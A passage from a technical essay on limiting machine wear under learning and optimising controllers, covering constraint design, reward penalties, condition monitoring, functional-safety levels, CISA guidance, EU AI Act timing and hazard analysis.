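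Plain engineering limits are simpler. A minimum run time keeps a machine on for a set period after each start. A rate limit requires |u_t − u_{t−1}| ≤ r, where u is the command and r is the largest permitted change. Srinivasa and colleagues remove commands that would exceed a battery's power or capacity before the controller chooses, so it cannot break those limits even when doing so would increase the reward. This method needs no neural network forecast, unlike the filter in the chiller trials, because simple arithmetic gives the battery's next charge.

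Forbidden ranges take more work, because the controller has to choose one side or the other. In Liebeskind and colleagues' predictive controller, the heat pump must either be off or run at 2% of full power or more:

$$0.02\,b \le u \le b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The same trick could have kept the turbines at Sayano-Shushenskaya out of the range where they shook. With that day's limits, the rule for a turbine's output P in megawatts would be

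$$570\,b \le P \le 265 + 375\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

A binary variable b can keep the turbine out of its rough range, which runs from 265 to 570 MW. When b is 0, the turbine stays between 0 and 265 MW, and when b is 1, it stays between 570 and 640 MW. The planner would also need a penalty for each change in b, because each change takes the turbine through the rough range.

These yes-or-no choices slow the calculation. Liebeskind and colleagues' predictive controller took about 4 seconds per decision, while a trained network took 22 millionths of a second. Four seconds is negligible for a controller that acts every 15 minutes but far too long for a turbine governor.

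A fixed limit does not penalise wear within the limit, so an optimiser may use the whole allowance. A cap of four starts an hour allows 96 a day, which would use up a compressor's life of 150,000 starts in a little over four years. An engineer who set the cap to prevent overheating may not have intended the compressor to start that often all day.

Some designers write a limit as a penalty in the reward, which weakens the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated submarine reactor that had lost its coolant pump. Eight heaters stood in for the reactor's heat. The controller earned one point for each heater in use and lost a constant c whenever the temperature reached the limit. The penalty is the same whether the reactor is one degree too hot or twenty, and if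 c is too small, the controller can score higher by running extra heaters and breaking the limit.

In Montana and colleagues' tests, the controller kept the temperature below the limit as the submarine tilted. They trained one version with sensor errors of up to 1 kelvin, and it began to let the temperature exceed the limit when the errors grew larger than that. A faulty sensor could also cause a hard limit on the measured temperature to fail, unless engineers set the limit low enough to allow for the error.

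### Steering towards a chosen lifetime

*A Health Aware Control Design for Extending the Remaining Useful Life* defines health-aware control as a combination of condition monitoring, prediction and control. One version gives the controller a target lifetime. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019) simulated a direct-current motor whose shaft wears as it turns. At full voltage the shaft failed after 3.4 seconds, and the target was 9 seconds.

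At each step, the program predicted the remaining useful life by assuming that the present voltage would continue until failure. The reward was

$$r = -\tfrac12\left(0.1\,i^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 10\,u^2 + 100\,(L^* - L)^2\right)$$

where i is the current, ω the speed, u the voltage, L the predicted remaining life, and L* the time left until 9 seconds. After about 1,500 simulated runs, the controller had learned to make the shaft last for roughly the desired time.

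The reward penalises a life that is too long as well as one that is too short, and has no term for useful work. In this model, wear is proportional to speed, so the shaft always fails after the same total rotation, 0.2 radians. The controller can therefore only spread that rotation over a longer time. This helps when a machine has to survive until a planned repair, but an owner who pays by the amount of work done gains nothing.

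Jha and colleagues assumed that the controller had the exact wear rate and starting wear. If the true rate is 25% higher than the assumed rate and the motor runs at a steady speed, the shaft fails after 7.2 seconds instead of the predicted 9. A measurement after 4.5 seconds would show that 62.5% of the shaft's life is gone instead of 50%, and the motor could still reach 9 seconds by slowing to 60% of its speed. If the true rate is 20% lower than assumed, the shaft lasts 11.25 seconds, so the motor has run more slowly than it needed to.

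*Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats wear as something the controller can never observe directly. The machine passes through a series of states from new to failed and can't improve without maintenance. A statistical model estimates the probability of each state from several noisy sensors, and the controller decides together what load to run and when to do maintenance. The paper applies the method to records of worn bearings and to NASA's simulated data on aircraft engines.

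Estimating the probability of wear helps a controller decide how hard to run a machine. Suppose a machine has a 20% chance of being badly worn, and running it at full load instead of half load earns an extra €300 today. If the machine is worn, full load has a 10% chance of causing a €10,000 breakdown. The expected loss is €200, so full load is worthwhile. Then a vibration reading arrives that is three times as likely from a worn machine as from a sound one. The chance of wear rises to 43% and the expected loss to about €430, so the controller should reduce the load. A controller that acted only on the most likely state would still treat the machine as sound.

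The method depends on records that show how the machine deteriorates at each load. The health estimator in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* does not need such records because a simulator supplies the true health of every joint during training. In a plant, engineers usually learn a bearing's true condition only when they open the machine.

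### Inferring limits that nobody wrote down

Experienced operators often respect undocumented limits. A program can look for these limits by comparing what the operators did with what a controller would have done if it had optimized only the stated objective. If the operators repeatedly gave up money to avoid some condition, they may have had a reason to avoid it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often an operator who cared only about cost would have entered the output range in question. If such an operator would have entered it on one day in ten, sixty days without an entry would have a probability of about 0.2%, which suggests a hidden limit. If the operator would have entered it on only one day in 10,000, sixty days without an entry would be almost certain whether or not a limit existed. Past data can therefore fail to reveal a limit that operators had no reason to approach,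 and a new tariff or optimiser may make it worthwhile to operate near that limit.

A program that learns limits from operators' behaviour can also learn the wrong ones. Operators may avoid a setting because of a fault that someone repaired years ago, and the program would keep that unnecessary limit. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, operators kept running a turbine whose vibration was far above its limit, so a program trained on their behaviour might have given vibration no weight.

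Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use the stated reward itself as evidence. They assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Let w̃ be the weights in the stated reward and w* the weights the designer really wants. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

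where φ̃ lists what the robot would encounter on average if it followed the stated reward in the training situation, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible w*. The robot then draws a sample of plausible rewards and picks the plan whose worst score across them is best.

The test used a simulated grid of dirt, grass and targets. The designer's map had no lava, but 5% of the squares in the test map did. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove through the lava. The robot that inferred the designer's intent avoided it more often, because a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed behaviour on the designer's map, so the robot could not rule one out. The task was much harder when the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a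 target.

None of these studies applied the idea to machine wear, but it might work as follows. Suppose engineers design a heating controller under a flat electricity tariff, and it starts the compressor once a day whether or not the reward penalises starts. The lack of a penalty then doesn't show that starts are harmless. If the electricity price later changes every 15 minutes, a controller that follows its reward literally may start the compressor 48 times a day. A cautious controller would stay closer to one start a day, because 48 is far from what occurred under the design conditions.

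This works only if the controller's inputs include a count of starts. Without one, the controller can't distinguish the fortieth start of the day from the first, so it detects nothing unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot can't infer a reward outside its set of possible rewards, and that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A cautious chiller controller, for example, might reject the unusually cold tower water that saved energy in the live trials.

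### Choosing between prices and limits

The case for weighting everything in the objective is that a fixed limit also implies a weight, but nobody sees it. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulations, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort took less than 1 kWh for the whole house at moderate comfort weights. For one learning algorithm, moving from the largest of the main weights to the strict limit took about 75 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided. Few owners would knowingly pay for that much electricity to keep a room one degree warmer for an hour. A strict cap on starts could waste money in the same way.

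People who prefer fixed limits object that penalties for wear can be set wrongly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that suitable penalties are hard to find and don't guarantee that the controller stays within a limit. If a penalty or reward is based on a proxy for wear, the controller can also satisfy the proxy without reducing wear. In one case, a reward for sharing the work equally led a controller to swap chillers every five minutes. But fixed limits can also fail if they count the wrong thing. For example, a cap on compressor starts doesn't stop a controller from constantly moving the valves.

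The effect of setting the wrong price on wear depends on how the damage grows. In the water-pump example, even a twentyfold overestimate of the wear from each start would not change the schedule. In the heat-pump example with a price that changes every 15 minutes, setting the wear price about a quarter too low leads to 48 starts a day instead of one or two. The owner still loses only about 15 cents a day, because each extra start does a small and similar amount of damage.

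A price on wear works badly when one more action can destroy the machine. Suppose a motor can safely start five times in an hour, but a sixth start burns out its windings, at a cost of €5,000. If the objective charges €1 per start, the controller will make the sixth start whenever doing so saves more than €1. A limit of five starts an hour prevents this, and nobody has to estimate the cost of a burnt-out motor. It is therefore sensible to price gradual wear and use fixed limits to prevent sudden damage. Designers can also publish the multiplier for each limit on average wear, so that owners can see what the limit costs them.

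These methods can still miss damage that nobody expects. Before the first shaft failed at Mohave, the engineers had no record of an earlier case. A planner designed to avoid unfamiliar arrangements might have flagged the connection of the generator through a single line with series capacitors. But it would also have flagged arrangements that were unusual but harmless, and after a grid fault every available arrangement may be unfamiliar.

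## Condition monitoring, independent protection and official rules

A wear term or a constraint helps only if its designer anticipated the kind of damage that occurs. Some safeguards don't depend on the controller's objective. Instruments can track the machine's condition, separate equipment can stop the machine at a fixed limit, and an older controller can be kept as a backup.

### What condition monitoring measures

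Condition monitoring means looking for signs of damage while a machine runs. For bearings, the usual sign is vibration. Each ball that rolls over a pit in the bearing's fixed outer ring gives it a small knock, and in a simple bearing the knocks repeat at

$$f = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where n is the number of balls, f_r the shaft's speed in turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls travel. With nine balls, d/D of 0.2 and a shaft turning 25 times a second, the knocks come 90 times a second. A vibration at 90 hertz that grows from month to month therefore points to the outer ring, whereas an unbalanced shaft mostly vibrates at 25 hertz.

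Temperature sensors pick up overloaded windings and badly lubricated bearings, though a failing bearing often vibrates for some time before it heats up. Metal particles in an oil sample show that parts are rubbing, and the mix of metals suggests which parts. In high-voltage equipment, engineers check for partial discharge, tiny sparks inside the insulation that slowly erode it. Counters record the starts and running hours that cause wear, but they can't detect the damage itself.

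Operators usually set an alarm level and a higher trip level for a reading. A pump might raise an alarm when its vibration reaches 4.5 millimetres per second and trip at 7.1, which gives staff time to plan a repair between the two. Even a long warning doesn't help if nobody has to act on it, as at Sayano-Shushenskaya, where the turbine's vibration passed its limit about two months before the accident.

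### False alarms and lead time

Published detection rates for bearing faults are often very high, but many come from laboratory rigs where researchers cut a fault into a bearing before recording it. Such tests provide little evidence of how early a monitor would detect natural damage or how often it would raise a false alarm.

Because faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a plant checks 100 pumps every week and five develop a bearing fault each year. A monitor that finds 90% of the faults gives four or five correct alarms a year. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of its 5,200 checks, staff get 52 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 13 is real. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false ones to about one every two years if the errors are independent. They would not be independent if a loose sensor gave the same wrong reading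 each week.

How much warning a plant gets before a breakdown depends on how often somebody checks the equipment. If a fault becomes detectable eight weeks before the breakdown, checking every four weeks gives four to eight weeks' warning. If a new bearing takes six weeks to arrive, about half of those warnings come too late. Weekly checks give at least seven weeks' warning, or six if the plant waits for a second alarm.

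*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers the use of AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or runs physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real faults, and warn that wrong alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes. Their example is an imaginary company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. These figures are targets, so they don't show what such systems achieve. The only risk listed for the example is that the company might replace parts too early, although a missed fault would probably cost it more.

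### What the controller's own figures leave out

Feedback control hides wear by compensating for it. Suppose a cooling valve holds a room at 21 °C when it is 40% open. As the valve clogs, the controller opens it to 50% and then 70% to keep the room at 21 °C. The temperature record looks normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The valve's average position would have shown the decline months earlier.

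A low electricity bill can be equally misleading, so an operator who wants to detect wear needs figures that the objective does not contain.

| Extra measure | What a rise suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Starts per day, and the shortest gap between starts | Compressor and motor wear, overheated windings | Whether each start was hot or cold |
| Total actuator travel and number of reversals | Worn seals, bearings and linkages | Damage while the actuator is still |
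| Entries into restricted ranges, and minutes spent there | Fatigue from vibration | Limits that nobody has identified |
| Average command needed for the same result | Clogging, leaks or lost efficiency | Sudden fractures |

Counts of events such as starts change much sooner than condition readings. If an old controller started a compressor twice a day and a new one started it three times a day, the 30-day count would rise from about 60 to about 90, while the compressor's vibration might not change for years. If starts varied at random, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in the count.

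Engineers who put some of these counts into the reward should keep at least one measure out of it as a check. CISA recommends recording the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions.

### Why trips sit outside the controller

A protection system has to work even when the controller causes the fault, so it needs its own sensors and valves. If the two shared a pressure sensor that stuck at a low reading, the controller would raise the pressure and the protection system would not trip. A controller that makes constant small corrections also wears out its valve, and a protection system that relied on the same valve might fail because the valve was stuck.

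The international standard IEC 61508 sets out how to design electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. The grade depends on the average chance that a function fails when needed if it acts no more than about once a year, and on its rate of dangerous failures if it acts more often or continuously.

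| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if used often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Testing matters as much as good parts do, because a trip that has silently failed looks exactly like one that nobody has needed. For a simple trip, the average chance of failure is roughly

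$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda\,\tau}{2}$$

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ the time between full tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. If the owner tests only every five years, it rises to 0.022 and the same equipment meets only SIL 1.

### Layers of protection and shared causes

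Suppose a controller loses control of the pressure in a vessel once every ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to fix the problem one time in ten. The trip fails one time in 200 (rounded up from the yearly-test figure above), and a mechanical relief valve fails one time in 100.

| Layer | Chance of failing | Dangerous pressure gets past this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | not applicable | Once in 10 years |
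| Alarm and operator | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| Trip | 1 in 200 | Once in 20,000 years |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | Once in 2 million years |

Engineers use the same arithmetic to set the required level. Without the trip, the vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years. If the owner accepts no more than one burst in a million years, the trip may fail at most one time in 100, which requires SIL 2.

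Multiplying the figures like this assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose that one time in 1,000 a single mistake, such as a maintenance crew leaving all three disabled after a job, knocks out every layer at once. The vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years, 200 times as often as the table suggests, and making the trip ten times as reliable would hardly help.

A new optimiser can also undermine the calculation without changing any of the safety equipment. If it saves energy by running close to the limit, and the pressure gets out of control five times a year instead of once in ten years, the events in the last column become 50 times as frequent. With the shared mistake included, the expected time between bursts falls to about 200 years. The trip has to act about once every two years instead of once a century. Anyone who installs a new controller should therefore count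 how often the alarms and trips act, even if they work every time.

### Wear that stays inside every limit

Trips compare a present reading with a limit. They work well against damage that quickly follows when a limit is exceeded, such as a burst vessel or a burnt-out winding. But a compressor that starts too often may never exceed any pressure, temperature or current limit, and by the time its vibration reaches the trip level, most of its life is gone. Functional-safety standards also focus mainly on harm to people and the environment, so they may not require a safety function for a pump that wears out early without harming either.

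Separate equipment could track the total use instead. Suppose a compressor can survive 50,000 starts and its owner wants it to last 15 years, which allows about nine starts a day. A simple counter that the controller cannot alter could raise an alarm when the average over a week passes nine starts a day, and hand control back to the old controller when it passes 18. Stopping the compressor would be a poor response, since nothing dangerous has happened and the building still needs cooling. Someone still has to respond to the alarm, because a controller that held steady at 17 starts a day would never trigger the handover and would wear out the compressor in about eight years.

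Trips also cause wear. A trip usually stops a machine abruptly from full load, and frequent trips put a turbine through the same changes of temperature and pressure that make ordinary cycling expensive. Setting the trip level lower to catch wear earlier could therefore do more harm than good.

### From advice to automatic control

Plants usually introduce a new controller in stages. At first it only gives advice, like the hotel valve controller in shadow mode. Plants then let it control a few settings within narrow limits, and widen its authority if the results are good. They keep the old controller ready to take over throughout.

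CISA recommends that owners test in a similar order, starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic non-production systems, with real hardware where possible, and only then testing in the working plant. Simulated controllers can speed this up where physical effects don't need modelling. Wear is a physical effect, so engineers can use these simulations to count commands but not to see how the commands affect a bearing.

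The agencies also want owners to set thresholds, such as a minimum level of performance or safety, below which a plant returns to a system without AI. They recommend limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can grow before an operator notices them. In their view, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such plants.

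When an idle controller takes over as the fallback, it may hold outdated values, and a sudden jump in its first command could strain the machine. If control returns to the new system as soon as the readings recover, it may switch back and forth between the two. Requiring staff to switch the new system back on by hand, as in the chiller trials, prevents this. Falling back to manual control requires operators who can still run the equipment themselves, and CISA warns that those who rely on AI may lose that skill. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses.

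Human approval is a weaker safeguard against wear than it may appear. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements for AI in critical infrastructure:

- The system acts without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits. They suggest this for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds.
- A person supervises and can interrupt, which they recommend for steady operation and predictive maintenance.
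- A person must approve each important action, such as restoring service after a failure.
- People set the goals, limits and rules in advance, and the system works within them.

An operator asked to approve each compressor start would probably agree, perhaps 48 times a day, because no single start is unreasonable. Slow wear also builds up during steady operation, when a supervisor has the least reason to intervene. A preset limit on total use controls this wear better than approval of each command.

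### What the agencies' guidance requires

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary and covers physical safety as well as cybersecurity. It advises owners to establish safe operating bounds for their equipment and to watch for changes in the AI that affect safety or performance. It doesn't specify those bounds or set any limit on wear, so each owner has to work out limits such as how many starts a compressor can withstand.

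The guidance mostly covers maintenance as a use for AI, in systems that predict when equipment will need repair. The agencies pay less attention to AI systems that increase the need for repair. They acknowledge that existing international AI standards are mostly written for ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

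As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties for safety components of critical infrastructure do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as partly applicable, with full effect in 2028.

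| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation comes into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in listed areas, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The 2027 duties will not apply to many systems already in use. Except for systems intended for public authorities, the Act will cover a high-risk system introduced before that date only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling that model if the design stays unchanged. For learning controllers, it may matter a good deal whether nightly retraining could count as a significant change.

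When the duties apply, according to Sharma and Pursiainen, suppliers will have to document high-risk systems, monitor them after sale and report incidents. People must be able to oversee the systems, where relevant with built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act doesn't prohibit fully automatic operation. Its duties are general and leave engineers to decide how many starts, or hours in a rough operating range, to allow.

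A controller designed only to save energy may fall outside these rules. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Parliament and Council explain in the regulation's introduction that systems intended only for performance optimisation or automation do not have a safety purpose. An energy-saving controller could still qualify if its malfunction endangered people or property, but in a specification failure the controller works as designed, so it is unclear whether wearing out a pump would count as a malfunction.

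The Act's original explanation is even narrower for infrastructure. Recital 55, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need to function. A plant's main controller fits that description poorly because the plant could not run without it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment became law, take the same approach. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for high-risk status: the AI must be a safety component, it must serve the operation of infrastructure such as water or electricity supply, and the organisation using it must be an officially designated critical entity. The same pump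 controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at another. An AI controller for a shopping centre's chillers would not normally be high-risk.

AI maintenance systems can fall inside or outside the high-risk category. One of the six safety functions in the draft is detecting maintenance needs that could directly endanger the infrastructure if ignored. Yet the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page of examples excludes a tool that predicts maintenance for gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The page includes AI pressure sensors in water supply but excludes grid optimisation by demand forecasting, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. Excluding AI on the basis of independent protection is sensible for explosions and blackouts, but a pump or pipeline can still wear out early while its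 safety systems work perfectly.

### Whether established protection is enough

Some engineers see no need to treat learning controllers differently. A trip set at 3,000 kPa acts at that level whether a formula, a neural network or a person raised the pressure. Engineers can test the trip, estimate its failure rate and keep it unchanged while the controller above it learns. Relays of this kind disconnected the generators in Xinjiang when oscillations from a wind farm twisted a shaft, although the problem came from elsewhere on the grid. The chiller trials ran for three months with fixed limits and the old rules as a fallback, and Luo and colleagues reported no broken equipment.

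This is good evidence about sudden damage but weak evidence about wear, because three months was too short for any wear to show. It also covers only limits that somebody had identified and measured.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI needs bounded autonomy, in which the limits on what it may do depend on the task and the consequences of an error. Their main reason is that AI trained on past data may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in the data. They propose bounded autonomy in addition to ordinary protection, and point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that covers the use of non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. They base their argument on earlier research on crises and accidents, and did not run an experiment comparing bounded and unbounded controllers.

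In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual methods of finding hazards, which they say work well when accidents come from broken parts and the system's behaviour is stable. A system that contains AI can be dangerous even when every part does what its designers intended, as in any specification failure. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers have used for years in other industries. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the whole control structure, ask how each command could be unsafe, and then look for reasons why the controller might give an unsafe command.

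For the command to start a chiller's compressor, the questions might produce the following.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The building overheats | High-temperature alarm |
| Given when it does harm | The compressor starts with cold oil | Oil-temperature interlock |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The compressor starts before the water flows | Flow switch |
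| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The compressor runs for three minutes at a time, 40 times a day | Often none |

Analysts looking for broken parts could easily miss the last row, because nothing in it is broken. But the compressor, rated for 50,000 starts, would last less than three and a half years. The analysts would next ask why the controller might behave like this, and find that its reward has no term for starts and its sensors don't count them.

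The method works only if someone lists early wear among the losses at the start. Analysts who thought only of injuries could fill in the whole table and stop at the flow switch. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated their framework on an imagined intelligence agency that monitors chat messages, so they didn't show that it finds more hazards in industrial plants than older methods do. They also left systems with several AI agents for later work.

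The accidents described earlier give some support for system-level analysis, but no support for the idea that only AI needs it. The controllers at Sayano-Shushenskaya and Square Butte were not learning systems, and both endangered the machines while working roughly as designed.

A hazard analysis of a fixed controller stays valid until somebody changes the controller or the plant, but a controller that retrains every night may behave differently a month after engineers approved it. Repeating the full analysis after every retraining is impractical, so engineers can keep the limits, counters and fallback outside the part that learns, and analyse what would happen if the learned part gave the worst commands those limits allow.
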